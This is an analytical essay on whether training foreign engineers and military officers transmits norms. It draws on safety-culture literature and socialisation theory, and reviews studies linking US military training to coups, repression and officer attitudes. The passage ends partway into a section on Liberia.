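# Does Training Foreign Engineers Transmit Safety Norms and Practices?

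## What it means for training to transmit a norm

Governments, companies and charities often pay for foreigners to train in their institutions. Armies take in officers from friendly countries, reactor suppliers teach the operators who will run the plants they sell, and AI safety organisations run fellowships and courses that draw people from abroad. The sponsors want to pass on skills, but many also hope that trainees will take home the host's standards of conduct, so that an officer who studied in a democracy defers to elected civilians, or an operator puts safety ahead of output. Researchers in fields including psychology, sociology, international relations and safety engineering have studied how people take on such standards.

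An engineer might spend a year at a chemical plant abroad (the host institution) and then return to her employer (the home institution). Neither her certificate nor her praise for the course would show that she brought a safety norm back, because she could earn the certificate and praise the course without changing her view of how an engineer ought to behave.

### Knowledge, skill, practice and norm

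A norm is a shared standard of how people in a given role ought to act. Training can also transmit knowledge, skills and practices. Suppose a pressure gauge at the host plant shows a value that nobody on the shift can explain, and the crew stops the process until somebody can. The engineer may gain the knowledge that an odd reading sometimes means a blocked line and not a faulty gauge, and the skill of stopping the process without damaging anything. She may also adopt the practice of routinely stopping when a reading can't be explained. She has adopted the crew's norm only if she comes to share their view that someone in her job ought to stop, and that a colleague who carries on has let the others down.

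A practice is what people in a role routinely do, whether or not they endorse the standard behind it, so a practice and a norm can each exist without the other. A crew may always stop the line when safety requires it, but only because an automatic trip forces it to or because the manager docks the pay of anyone who carries on. Another crew may firmly believe in stopping but seldom do it because lost output reduces its bonus. An exam can test an engineer's knowledge, a simulator can test her skill, and the plant's log records how often she stopped the line. An observer who wants to identify the norm has to look at what she does when the manager is away and the line is behind schedule, and at how her colleagues treat her afterwards.

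The nuclear industry ran into the same problem after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the accident but left its meaning open. The group later defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which establishes that nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", receive "the attention warranted by their significance". Less formally, safety culture is the habits and priorities that lead an organisation to put safety above output and schedule.

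The group held that good practices are not enough if staff apply them mechanically. It wanted people to stop and think when a problem arises and to avoid shortcuts. Several of the questions it wrote for assessors would help to distinguish a practice from a norm: whether staff follow procedures even when quicker methods are available, what an operator would do on reaching a written step he thought was a mistake, and whether co-workers think well of people who take care over safety.

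The definition covers organisations as well as people. The IAEA group described two components: a framework for which managers are responsible, and the attitudes of the staff who work within it. A year abroad can change an engineer's attitudes, but she cannot take home the host plant's framework (who may order a stop, how the bonus works, whether managers punish people who report their own errors), and she returns to whatever framework her employer has. The group also wrote that the working environment greatly influences individual attitudes, which is a reason to expect hers to drift back.

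Wahlström, in the 1995 conference paper *Some Cultural Flavors of Safety Culture*, called the concept of safety culture inherently vague. He worried that managers would improve its indicators without improving safety, and that visiting assessors would judge a plant by the customs of their own countries. He reported that even Finland's two nuclear plants had different cultures. But he did not claim that everything is relative, because then no one could learn from another country. If he is right, an evaluator at the home plant should not look for an exact copy of the host's routine. For example, if only the shift supervisor at the home plant may halt the line, the engineer's equivalent of stopping it might be to wake the supervisor at night.

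### How people take on a norm

Socialisation is the process by which a newcomer takes on a group's norms. Checkel (2013) reviewed half a century of research on it in *Socialization and Organized Political Violence* and described its end point as internalisation, which means following a norm because one believes it is right, even without reward or supervision.

Training can transmit a norm in more than one way. *Social States*, Johnston's study of China's part in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000, examines persuasion, social influence and mimicking. Persuasion might mean that an instructor takes the engineer through the investigation of an explosion that began with an ignored gauge, and that she argues back and ends up agreeing. Social influence works through her wish for the crew's good opinion, as when she notices that people go quiet around a colleague who carried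 on instead of stopping. Mimicking takes less thought than either. She is new and unsure, so she does what everyone else does.

Watching engineers follow a safety practice in the control room does not show why they follow it. Goodman and Jinks (2005) made the same point about governments in *International Law and State Socialization*. Coercion, persuasion and acculturation all change behaviour, so changed behaviour alone cannot reveal which of them was at work. Acculturation here means taking on the ways of the surrounding culture without weighing their merits, which roughly covers both social pressure and imitation. It often produces "public conformity without private acceptance".

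The distinction would matter less if the host could go on watching. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, looked back on experiments from the 1950s about how deep influence goes and how long it lasts. He separated three processes:

- Compliance is going along with someone to win a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. It shows only when that person can observe the result.
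- Identification is going along to keep up a relationship that forms part of how one sees oneself. It needs no observer, but it shows only while the relationship is on one's mind.
- Internalisation is going along because the conduct fits one's own values. It tends to show whenever those values bear on the matter.

Kelman tested this in an experiment reported in 1958. Black first-year college students in the United States heard a recorded interview about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. Some heard a speaker presented as having power to give or withhold things they needed, others an attractive figure, others a credible expert, and a control group heard a speaker with none of these traits. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one that the speaker would see, one that he would not see but that kept him in mind, and one that he would not see and that did not keep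 him in mind. Students who heard the powerful speaker showed a changed attitude when he would see their answers. With the attractive speaker, the change depended on having him in mind. With the credible speaker, it did not depend on whether he would see the answers or was kept in mind.

An engineer who trains abroad meets close counterparts of these conditions. During her year abroad, her hosts can see what she does. When they send her an alumni questionnaire two years later, they cannot see her plant, but the questionnaire reminds her of them. When she sees a strange gauge reading on a night shift at home, her hosts are neither watching nor on her mind, and this is the condition that matters for safety. An alumni survey can therefore collect the right answers from people who have only identified with the host.

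In an earlier experiment, Kelman gave seventh-grade pupils a message about comic books that went against their views, then asked them to write essays. Pupils whom he pushed hard to agree, with the promise of an attractive reward, conformed more in their essays, but pupils with a freer choice changed their attitudes more. Schoolchildren's views on comic books may be a poor guide to how engineers learn safety norms, but the result suggests that marking trainees on whether they profess the host's values may encourage them to conform without changing their attitudes much.

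Some scholars value results short of internalisation. Checkel distinguishes people who have learned to play a role, whether or not they agree with it, from people who accept the group's norms as right. Acharya (2011), in *Asian Regional Institutions and the Possibilities for Socializing the Behavior of States*, added a middle case in which Viet Nam, India and China changed their conduct towards their neighbours a good deal without permanently changing their values. Goodman and Jinks argue that shallow conformity can deepen, because audiences hold people to what they have professed and people dislike professing what they do not believe.

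Role-playing can produce safe conduct, as when an engineer stops the line only because she sees that as her role. Its weakness, particularly for training abroad, is that her home plant may not give her that role. Internalisation is more durable, but in Kelman's account internalised conduct does not always prevail over competing values and the demands of the situation.

### From the course to the accident rate

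The claim that training abroad makes a home plant safer consists of several linked claims. Each needs its own evidence, and something other than the training could produce that evidence.

| Link | What would show it | What else could produce the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to the norm | The syllabus, and what host crews do in front of trainees | A syllabus that lists the norm while host crews ignore it |
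| Changed belief | Trainees' answers before and after, beside those of untrained colleagues | Trainees who give the answers the host wants |
| Changed conduct under pressure at home | Records of stops made when output was behind | A new company rule, or an inspector on site |
| Changed organisation | Authority, bonuses and promotions that protect people who stop | A regulator's demands after an accident |
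| Fewer accidents | Accident and near-miss rates over many years | New equipment, lower output, less reporting, luck |

Exposure does not guarantee a change in belief. Early researchers tended to assume that enough contact with a group would change people's beliefs, but Checkel reports that this assumption has found little support outside the laboratory. Socialisation often fails, and people resist it. In his view, it works better when learners are fairly young and have few prior convictions on the subject, when the teacher has high status and contact is intense, and when teaching relies on discussion instead of lectures. A mid-career engineer arrives with years of habits from her own plant, and when she returns, her old colleagues start socialising her back into them.

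An engineer may also believe in a safety norm and not act on it. She can say on a questionnaire that she would stop production without facing any consequences, but doing so at home may cost the shift its bonus and turn the production manager against her.

If she does stop, that is one engineer on one shift. The organisation has changed only if other people stop too, including those who never went abroad, and continue to do so after she leaves. Written rules can be misleading evidence of such a change. Goodman and Jinks describe states that ratify human rights treaties and enact liberal constitutions while their day-to-day government stays much as it was, and a plant can likewise adopt a "stop if unsure" rule while daily work stays much the same. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the study of industrial disasters to AI, describes organisations that carry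 out risk management as an end in itself, disconnected from any reduction in risk.

Even a real change in the organisation may not reduce accidents. Kroll and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system, so an accident can happen when no single component has failed. One of their examples is a machine learning model that allocated care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers were worried about bias, so they already held the relevant norm, but they used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for medical need. Because Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated how ill they were.

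A safeguard can also lose its value in a new setting. According to the same account, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8 airliner. The airliner's version differed in ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. Stopping the line could also be dangerous if an engineer's home plant runs a reaction that needs constant cooling and an abrupt halt cuts off the coolant.

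A fall in accidents does not show that the training worked either, since the plant may have bought better valves in the same year. Serious accidents are also rare enough that a careless plant can go a long time without one.

### Two illustrative calculations

The figures in both examples are invented.

Suppose that 60% of returned trainees hold the stopping norm, compared with 40% of colleagues who stayed at home. Suppose also that before the trainees left, 55% of them and 40% of their colleagues already held it. Then 15 points of the 20-point gap are a selection effect, meaning a difference between trained and untrained people that existed before the training. The share among trainees rose by only 5 points.

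Even those 5 points have to be compared with the change among colleagues who never left. If an explosion at a neighbouring plant raised the colleagues' share from 36% to 40% over the same year, the trainees gained only 1 point more than their colleagues (5 − 4). If the colleagues' share instead fell from 45% to 40%, the trainees did 10 points better (5 + 5), and the year abroad may have preserved a norm that was weakening at home. Both calculations assume that the trainees' share would have changed by the same amount as their colleagues' had they stayed, which is hard to verify.

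Selection effects are likely wherever employers send their most conscientious staff or the keenest people apply. Checkel found that these effects undermined much of the older research on armies, because recruits who had supposedly absorbed military values already held them when they joined. He found the same flaw in some recent studies of European institutions. Evaluators can do better by questioning trainees before they leave for the programme and by following similar applicants who did not get a place. The comparison is stronger still if places are filled by lottery.

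The other example follows 100 trainees along the chain. The course changes the minds of 30. Half of those act on the norm under pressure at home, which leaves 15, and a fifth of the 15 reach posts with the authority to change how the plant works, which leaves three:

100 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 3

An evaluator who surveyed the graduates could truthfully report that the course changed the minds of nearly a third of them, even though hardly any graduates were in a position to reform a plant.

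Each share applies only to the people who got through the step before, so an evaluator cannot assume that the figure for engineers in general applies. A fifth of all engineers may reach senior posts, but engineers who stop the line reduce their employers' output, and if only a tenth of them are promoted, the expected number falls to 1.5. The prestige of foreign training might instead raise their chances of promotion. Doubling any one share doubles the result, so a sponsor could gain as much by helping twice as many graduates into senior posts as by persuading twice as many trainees in the classroom.

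The calculation leaves out graduates who persuade their own shift to follow the norm without holding a senior position, and those who privately doubt the norm but enforce it because their job requires it. It also doesn't show how much three engineers can influence their workplaces. They may each be isolated if they work at different companies, but if they work at one plant and one of them sets the bonus scheme, they might change what everyone else there does.

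## US military training and the later conduct of recipient armies

Most research on how foreign training affects armies is about US programmes, which are very large and relatively transparent. Seymour and McLauchlin (2020), in *Does U.S. military training incubate coups in Africa?*, report 2.4 million trainees between 1999 and 2016, at a cost of more than $20 billion. More than half of them went through country-wide programmes in Iraq and Afghanistan. PRI (2022), a US public radio organisation, puts the figure without those two countries at 971,054. Many of the courses lasted only a few days.

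International Military Education and Training (IMET) accounts for 11% of the trainees and 14% of the spending, according to a count by the Network for Strategic Analysis, a Canadian research group. IMET pays for foreign officers to take courses that range from a few weeks in their own country to a year in the United States. The State Department funds the program and the armed services teach the courses, according to a government textbook, the Defense Security Cooperation University's *Introduction to Security Cooperation*.

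Under a 1976 act, which Congress amended in 1978 and 1991, these training programmes should pass on the US military's professional values, including respect for democracy, according to an article in The Conversation. The most relevant norm here is civilian control, which means that soldiers obey the civilian government and do not try to replace it. In *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, Savage and Caverley (2017) chose to study IMET partly because its curriculum explicitly covers human rights and relations between soldiers and civilians. They reasoned that if US training transmits liberal norms at all, the effect should be easiest to see in IMET.

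Most IMET students may not have been taught those norms in class. Kurlantzick's *Reforming the International Military Education and Training Program* cites a 2011 study in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that most IMET programmes did not include material on human rights and democracy. Kurlantzick also criticised the lack of any system for tracking who had attended. Civilian control was never the government's first priority either. The State Department describes the primary goal of all its military training as regional stability through closer military relations.

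### More democracy or more coups?

Some scholars think daily life in the host country matters more than the classroom. Atkinson (2010) argues in *Does Soft Power Matter?* that foreign officers who study in the United States see how soldiers behave in a democracy. They often bring their families and send their children to local schools, and they share a professional identity with their hosts. They must then return home, where they already hold positions in the state. Atkinson contrasts them with Chinese students at US universities, many of whom kept to a small group of compatriots or never returned to China.

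In *Constructivist Implications of Material Power* (2006), which covers 1972 to 2000, Carol Atkinson found that taking part in military exchanges made nondemocratic states more likely to move towards more liberal institutions. Her 2010 study covers 1980 to 2006 and adds civilian exchanges and respect for human rights. She again concluded that exchanges can help spread liberal practices in authoritarian states. Ruby and Gibler (2010) found that countries whose senior officers had attended US war colleges had fewer coups.

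Savage and Caverley found that coup attempts led or backed by the army were more likely in years when a country received IMET training. They compared the number of IMET students from each of 189 countries between 1970 and 2009 with two lists of coup attempts. The chance of such an attempt was 5.3% in years when a country received training and 2.7% in years when it received none.

Countries that receive training differ from those that do not, so the authors also controlled for national income, economic growth, time since the last coup, regime type and many other factors. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in the number of people trained still roughly doubled the predicted probability of a coup attempt the following year. The relationship held among democracies alone, where teaching about civilian control ought to be least controversial, and when the authors added students from the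 Combating Terrorism Fellowship Program, which began in 2002 and takes fairly senior officers.

Coup attempts were about twice as likely in years with training, but still rare. The raw figures imply about 53 attempts per 1,000 country-years with training, compared with 27 per 1,000 without it, and nearly 95% of the years with training passed without an attempt. The data also cover countries, not individuals, so they cannot show that the trained officers were the plotters.

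McLauchlin, Seymour and Boulanger Martel (2022), in *Tracking the rise of United States foreign military training*, then built a dataset of all the US programmes and repeated the analysis. They found the link with coups in only one programme, IMET. They found no link when they pooled all the programmes, or for the Regional Centers for Security Studies, which, like IMET, teach officers senior enough to lead a coup.

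Other work on Africa is also more favourable to training. Seymour and McLauchlin report that researchers at RAND, a US think tank, doubted any link between training and coups there. They also cite a dissertation by Joyce, who found that US training reduced, on average, both military involvement in politics and human rights violations. But Martinez Machain's *School of influence* (2024), which used global data and a new Latin American sample, found that training focused on human rights improved security forces' respect for those rights only in very limited cases.

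### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as training. IMET supplies about a ninth of all trainees, so if a typical country's IMET numbers rose by half, its total would rise by only 5 or 6%. A real IMET effect could easily go undetected in the pooled data. Ruby and Gibler's sample contains only the two most senior grades of war college students, and most of their home governments paid for the course. Savage and Caverley point out that coup leaders often come from lower ranks, and that a poor country would not have bought this training without aid. It is quite possible that IMET makes lower-ranking officers from poorer countries more likely to attempt coups, and that war colleges have the opposite effect on senior officers from richer countries.

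The choice of outcome matters at least as much. Suppose an army refuses to fire on crowds demanding the fall of a dictator. This would count as a success in a study of democracy if elections followed, but as a failure in a study of coups if the army removed him itself, although the officers might have had the same beliefs in both cases. US courses teach respect for human rights along with obedience to civilians, and an officer who serves an abusive government cannot always do both. So neither a coup nor obedience to a dictator proves whether an officer accepted what he was taught.

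Atkinson's findings therefore contradict Savage and Caverley's less than they first appear to. Savage and Caverley accept that training may make an army less willing to defend a dictator, because its officers have become more independent of him. The same independence could help a democratic movement in one country and lead to a coup in another. If so, Atkinson's results would not show that officers had adopted democratic values.

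The hardest part is comparing trained countries with untrained ones. The United States often trains armies to improve their relations with civilians, so it goes to places already prone to coups, such as Mali. This would create a link between training and coups even if the training did nothing. But US law also requires the government to cut off IMET when soldiers overthrow an elected government, and Savage and Caverley found that countries received more training the longer they had gone without a coup. Both patterns would hide a link. It is not obvious which bias is larger, and Savage and Caverley concede that even comparing closely matched countries does not remove the problem. Joyce, McLauchlin and Seymour (2024) observe in *Train the World* that past work largely overlooked which countries receive training.

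IMET also selects among officers, looking for those with leadership potential. This alone should not raise a country's coup rate, because its ambitious officers would be in the army with or without an American course. But it makes a list of US-trained coup leaders weak evidence that the training causes coups. In many armies, foreign courses are a normal part of a successful career. Assimi Goïta, who took power in Mali in 2020, had trained for years alongside US special forces, but he had also studied at a German-American centre, and two of his colleagues had reportedly just been on a course in Moscow.

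Better data on recent training may not be available soon. Security Force Monitor, which turns the US government's annual training reports into a database, says two reports covering 2021 to 2023 are years late.

### The School of the Americas

Researchers can study the School of the Americas more closely because they have its students' names, courses and dates of attendance. The US Army opened the school in the Panama Canal Zone in 1946 to train Latin American soldiers. After the Cuban Revolution of 1959, its training shifted towards fighting communist movements in the students' own countries. The school moved to Georgia in 1984 and has been called the Western Hemisphere Institute for Security Cooperation since 2001. Several of its graduates became dictators or led campaigns of torture and killing.

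Scharpf and Savage (2025), in *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, used records of 22,000 course attendances to test whether the effects of training depended on the subject taught. They compared counterinsurgency courses, which prepare soldiers to fight armed groups at home, with courses in conventional warfare against other armies. They also looked beyond coups, since officers can dictate policy without seizing power. Counterinsurgency courses increased soldiers' influence over politics, while conventional courses stabilised civilian control, so a study that only counted trainees would have mixed two opposite effects.

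Governments chose the courses for a reason, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the training. Using more than 60,700 attendance records from the school, Scharpf argues in *Why Governments Have Their Troops Trained Abroad* (2020) that governments first sent a few soldiers to show diplomatic commitment, then sent more when they faced threats that called for skills they lacked at home. A government facing an insurgency will probably want more counterinsurgency training, and will probably also give its generals a larger say in politics, whatever they learned in Panama. Scharpf and Savage relied on the broad spread of counterinsurgency training after the Cuban Revolution. This helps because the change reached many countries at once, but governments still decided how many people to send.

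Martin and Romero (2024), in *The (Unintended?) Effects of US Military Training During the Cold War*, studied what graduates did once they held a command. They first examined 18 countries between 1951 and 1991, using a standard index of democracy that runs from −10 to 10. For every 100 additional officers below the rank of general trained over the previous five years, the index fell by 0.15 to 0.18 points, and by about 0.6 points after five years. These are small changes. Martin and Romero found no significant effect for enlisted soldiers, who have little authority when they go home, or when they ran the same analysis on US economic and military aid.

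Their more ambitious test concerns Argentina, where a military dictatorship abducted and killed thousands of people between 1976 and 1983. It worked as follows:

1. They matched the names of the school's graduates with lists of the officers who commanded each military zone, for every quarter from mid-1975 to the end of 1982.
2. They used the government's register of victims to count disappearances in each of 511 local districts in each quarter.
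3. They compared each district with itself at other times and with other districts in the same wider military area in the same quarter. This removes lasting differences between places, as well as events that affected a whole area.
4. The army did not post its commanders at random, so they looked for something that would make a graduate's presence more likely without depending on local violence. They took graduates from the other 17 countries, assumed that each rose through the ranks as fast as the rules allowed, and worked out how many would be senior enough to command in each quarter. For every district they averaged these numbers, weighting each country by the distance to its capital.
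5. They then used only the part of the variation in graduates' postings that this prediction could account for. Economists call the prediction an instrument.

The fourth step assumes that violence in an Argentine district could not have influenced how many officers Peru or Brazil had sent to the school years before. With the instrument, having a graduate in command raised the probability of at least one disappearance in a quarter by 19 percentage points and the number of disappearances by 54%. (The paper's introduction gives 33 points, but the table of results gives 19.) The paper's estimates imply that Argentina would have had 14.5% fewer disappearances if none of the commanders had attended the school, and that most would therefore have happened anyway.

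There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The whole finding depends on step four, because without the instrument a graduate's effect on the probability of a disappearance was less than one percentage point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Martin and Romero infer that the army sent graduates to places with less repression, which masked the graduates' effect. But step three had already removed lasting differences between districts, so the army would have had to send graduates to places at unusually quiet times. Errors in the lists of commanders, which came from a human rights website because Martin and Romero had no access to official records, could also have pulled the estimate made without the instrument towards zero.

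The instrument is valid only if other countries' graduates are related to Argentine disappearances solely through who was in command. An insurgency that spread across a border, for example, could have led the neighbouring country to send more officers to the school and Argentine commanders to crack down harder on the districts closest to that border, whether or not those commanders had been to Panama. Comparing districts within the same military area reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

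Even a perfect instrument would not remove the selection effect among officers, because the Argentine army may have picked its hardliners for the course. In *Still Training to Torture?*, Blakeley (2006) was sceptical of research that correlated individuals' attendance with their later abuses, and thought that critics of the school could make a stronger case in other ways.

Martin and Romero repeated the analysis in Colombia for the years after 1991 and found that disappearances rose by around 35% under brigade commanders who had attended the school. Most of these commanders had attended as academy students, years before they became generals. The Colombian register does not record who committed each crime, so its counts include victims of guerrillas and paramilitaries as well as those of the army. Martin and Romero found no sign that graduates fought the guerrillas more often than other commanders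 did.

What the school taught is also in dispute. In *How the US Trained Latin America's Military*, Haugaard (1997) called manuals declassified by the Pentagon and the CIA "convincing proof" that the United States had trained soldiers to commit massive abuses. Martin and Romero report that Dick Cheney, then US defence secretary, flagged illicit content in five of the school's seven manuals in 1991 and advised recalling them. In a later version of their study, *Soft Training, Hard Repression*, they themselves found no explicit instruction to target civilians, but concluded that the manuals blurred the line between fighting insurgents and controlling the population.

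Part of the 2024 version's evidence for this came from software that measured the emotional tone of the words around terms such as "civilian" and "army". The words near "civilian" were the least positive. This measure is crude because a counterintelligence manual about suspects and interrogations will seldom use positive language about anyone. The manuals also came after most of the Argentine training. The school distributed them between 1987 and 1991, whereas Argentina had sent most of its officers between 1966 and 1974. Earlier classes may have taught similar material, since the manuals drew on Army and CIA sources from the 1950s and 1960s, but the manuals are indirect evidence of what the Argentine commanders learned.

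In surveys of Latin American civilians between 2000 and 2020, Martin and Romero found that people whose generation and home area had more exposure to the school's graduates were more likely to prefer democracy to other forms of government, by 2.4 percentage points for every 100 graduates. The same people trusted the army and police less, by about five points. Martin and Romero attribute both changes to the experience of repression. An evaluator who saw only the first result could easily mistake it for evidence that the school's democratic lessons had spread through society.

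### The human capital argument

Savage and Caverley think the values in the syllabus matter much less than the human capital (skills, prestige and connections) that officers take home. Most aid can be turned to other uses. A government that receives free weapons can spend the money it saves on protecting itself from its own army, for example by buying off officers or creating a rival force. It can't do this with an officer's training, which stays with the officer. Training therefore strengthens the army relative to the government, even if every lesson is about obedience.

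During Iraq's war with Iran, Saddam Hussein accepted large numbers of advanced weapons but refused to send soldiers abroad to learn how to use them, apparently because he feared they would come back as a threat to him.

Coups usually involve a few people and little fighting, and they succeed when the plotters convince the rest of the army that they have already won, so US-trained officers need not be brilliant tacticians to lead one. Amadou Sanogo, who led a coup in Mali in 2012, had studied English in Texas, intelligence in Arizona and infantry tactics in Georgia, and had worked with the Marines in Virginia. He went home to teach English to soldiers, which made him popular with the ranks, and he wore a US Marine Corps pin that set him apart from other officers. In Gambia, three of the four junior officers who began the 1994 coup had attended courses in the United States a few years earlier.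 Trained officers are also hard to punish because they are hard to replace. After a failed coup in Thailand in 1981, 52 plotters, led by US-trained officers, spent five weeks in detention, took part in an apology ceremony and rejoined the army.

Such stories show that the mechanism is possible but not that it is common, and the statistical evidence for it is mixed. Savage and Caverley found no significant link between coups and other US military aid, as their argument predicts. They also found no link between training and coups that lacked military backing. They reasoned that if officers had absorbed liberal values, civilian plotters should have grown bolder, because the army would be less likely to use violence against them. But these coups made up only 11% of the total, or roughly 35 country-years, so a real effect would be easy to miss.

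McLauchlin and colleagues found no link in programmes that put less emphasis on liberal values, which is harder to reconcile with the argument. Savage and Caverley had expected a stronger link in those programmes, which would add to the army's power without teaching restraint. Defenders of the argument could reply that most of the other courses are too short, or their students too junior, to make a difference, and that an IMET place carries unusual prestige. That may be right, but showing it would take evidence of how officers at home regard each course.

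The School of the Americas studies suggest that the content of training matters too. Scharpf and Savage found that conventional warfare courses strengthened civilian control, so not all training strengthens the army against the government. Perhaps skills threaten a government mainly when they are useful inside the country. Or perhaps counterinsurgency courses also taught officers to see politics as their business, in which case the training did transmit a norm, though not the one that US law describes. Martin and Romero describe their results as evidence of a human capital channel, but they also found that graduates had no more success against armed groups, so any advantage the school gave them did not show up in fighting guerrillas.

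Savage and Caverley allow that norms may still play a part. They suspect that officers most readily adopt a norm they already find attractive, that of a professional identity separate from their government. In the United States that identity comes with a firm rule against political interference, but in a country with weak institutions it may encourage officers to think they could run things better than the politicians. Researchers cannot use national statistics to distinguish this effect from that of greater skill and prestige, although surveys of officers can come closer.

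*African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026) argues that US counterterrorism strategy in West Africa is raising the risk of coups. It followed an attempted coup in December 2025 in Benin, which had long kept its army under civilian control. Seymour and McLauchlin had similar worries about Goïta's special forces unit in Mali, where intensive training may have created a disciplined, powerful group in a barely functioning state. But they also point to Chad, where foreign training of elite forces may have helped protect an authoritarian government from coups. The effect of training on coup risk may depend largely on whether the best-trained unit is loyal to the ruler, which the trainers do not control.

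## What US-trained officers believe and how they say they would act

Researchers have recently surveyed soldiers in Hungary, Tunisia, Liberia and Turkey, comparing those who trained in the United States with others in the same army who did not. National statistics do not allow this comparison. None of these armies chose its trainees by lottery, so the two groups may have differed before the training.

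### Hungary: higher marks for the host's values

About 3,000 Hungarians have attended IMET courses since 1991. In *Improving Foreign Militaries*, Fabian (2020) surveyed 140 of these graduates and 210 Hungarian soldiers who had never attended, and interviewed 14 graduates. He had served in the Hungarian military for 24 years. Most courses covered ordinary military subjects but included short presentations on democracy, human rights and civilian control. IMET also takes trainees and their families to museums, historic sites and cultural events, and all but eight of the 140 graduates had been to at least one.

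In a later summary, *Coup-plotters, Human Rights Violators, And Dictators Are The Exceptions Not The Norm*, Fabian says he asked both groups to rate the importance of democratic values, human rights and civilian control from 1 to 10. Graduates gave significantly higher ratings.

Fabian drew the units by lot and tossed a coin to choose among the people present on the day. This made his sample more representative of the Hungarian forces, but it did not affect who had gone to the United States. He also matched graduates with non-graduates of similar rank, age and gender. He could not match them on their beliefs before the course, because nobody had asked about them then.

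In one of the studies he reviews, Jungdahl and Lambert questioned international students at the US National Defense University in 2010 both before and after their course. They found that the students valued democracy and human rights more by the end. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and the students gave their second set of answers just after finishing the course, when, in Kelman's terms, their hosts were still very much on their minds.

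The results on civilian control are less clear. The dissertation reports that graduates respected it more than other soldiers did. *Foreign Military Training and Socialization* (Fábián and Boutton, 2024), another study of Hungarian officers, again found graduates more favourable to human rights and democracy, but these graduates did not believe that the military should stay out of policymaking. The findings could both be right, because the dissertation's hypothesis concerned military intervention in domestic politics, and an officer can oppose a coup while wanting a say in policy. Graduates may also have learned to want a say by watching Americans.

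### Tunisia: learning from what the hosts do

Grewal (2022), in *Norm Diffusion through US Military Training in Tunisia*, argues that trainees take home the whole relationship between soldiers and politicians that they see in the host country, including parts that nobody set out to teach them. He compared Tunisians who had trained in the United States with Tunisians who had trained in France. Both hosts are democracies with civilian control, but their armies behave differently:

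- American soldiers vote in large numbers. In a 2009 survey of about 4,000 US Army officers, 93% said that serving personnel should vote. French soldiers could not vote until 1945 and still may not join political parties.
- Since the Second World War, 77% of US presidents and 70% of defence secretaries had at some point been commissioned officers. The French figures are 40% for presidents and 23% for defence ministers.

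Tunisia suits the comparison because it sends its officers almost exclusively to these two countries for training. Its army follows the French model. Tunisian law had always barred soldiers from voting until parliament allowed them to take part in the 2018 local elections. No retired officer had served as defence minister.

Grewal ran two surveys. In 2016 he questioned 72 members of an association of retired officers, nearly all colonels or the rank just above. Of these, 39 had studied in the United States, 32 only in France and one in Turkey. In 2018 he used Facebook advertisements to reach younger people, and 253 respondents said they were serving or had served in the military. Only 28 had trained in the United States and 19 in France, while 187 had never trained abroad.

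US-trained respondents were more willing to accept political roles for soldiers on all four questions Grewal asked. Among the retired officers, they scored about 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale than French-trained officers on whether soldiers should have the right to vote and whether the defence minister should be a retired officer. In the online survey, they scored 1.2 points higher on whether it was appropriate for soldiers to vote and 1.1 points higher on whether the president should be a retired officer. These gaps remained after he controlled for rank, home region, support for democracy and opinions of the politicians then in office.

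US training seems to have weakened opposition more than it created enthusiasm, at least among the senior officers. Only 17% of the whole retired group wanted soldiers to be allowed to vote, and 4% wanted a retired officer as defence minister.

Officers who already wanted a political role might have chosen to go to the United States, so Grewal asked officers how they had come to train in one country or the other. Tunisia had usually sent them wherever there was a free place in their specialty that year. The best graduates of the national war college, usually seven, could choose, but the officers said that such choices depended on language, or occasionally on perks such as being able to buy a car. None mentioned how the host country's soldiers dealt with politicians.

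He also asked about three matters on which France and the United States are alike. Both have a single officer at the head of the armed forces, neither gives its legislature a military adviser, and both are democracies. The US-trained and French-trained officers gave much the same answers. If one group had a greater general taste for politics, it should have stood out here too, for instance by wanting a military adviser in parliament.

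This check is quite convincing for the retired officers. It is weaker for the online survey, where the margin of error on these questions was too wide to rule out a gap of about one point, roughly the size of the gaps Grewal found. Language is also a problem, because officers who already spoke English were more likely to go to the United States and could have followed American politics without leaving Tunis.

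People with no foreign training gave answers close to those of the French-trained, as one would expect if time in France reinforced Tunisian habits and time in the United States changed them. But the 13 people who had trained in other Western countries were almost as favourable to soldiers voting as the US-trained were. That group is too small to settle anything, but American training may not be the only kind that teaches support for soldiers voting.

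In interviews, officers said their time abroad had influenced their views. A retired officer who had trained in the United States and noticed that his American colleagues could vote told Grewal that "we are influenced—whether we want it or not". Another had been in France during a debate over whether officers could form unions. He decided that unions would divide the army, and he applied the same reasoning to voting in Tunisia.

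A party of retired officers ran in Tunisia's 2019 parliamentary elections, and three of its five founders had studied in the United States. One of them, Mustapha Saheb Ettabaa, said he would be willing to serve as defence minister and pointed to the retired generals in Donald Trump's team. He had trained in the United States in the 1980s, so he must have learned about Trump's generals long after he went home. Grewal thinks graduates keep absorbing the host country's norms through the news and American friends. Alternatively, Ettabaa may have wanted the job anyway and found a convenient precedent.

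Grewal found no sign that the differences depended on how long officers had spent abroad. This fits poorly with his account that trainees learn mainly by watching their hosts, since a longer stay should then have a larger effect. The samples may be too small to detect such a pattern.

The difference between what hosts teach and what they merely do is not always clear either. The US Defense Department officially encourages its own personnel to vote, and some foreign trainees have been on organised visits to a candidates' debate and a polling station. But IMET's designers did not intend it to put retired generals into foreign cabinets. If Grewal is right, a host cannot choose which of its habits trainees will copy, and visiting engineers who see a plant's crews take shortcuts may take those shortcuts home along with the rules they were taught.

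### Liberia: when two norms conflict

Liberia's army has already had to choose between respecting human rights and obeying civilian leaders. The United States had been training the army for 18 years when, in April 1979, President William Tolbert ordered soldiers to fire on people protesting a planned rise in the price of rice. The soldiers obeyed, and more than 40 protesters died. The order caused deep resentment and contributed to a bloody coup the following year.

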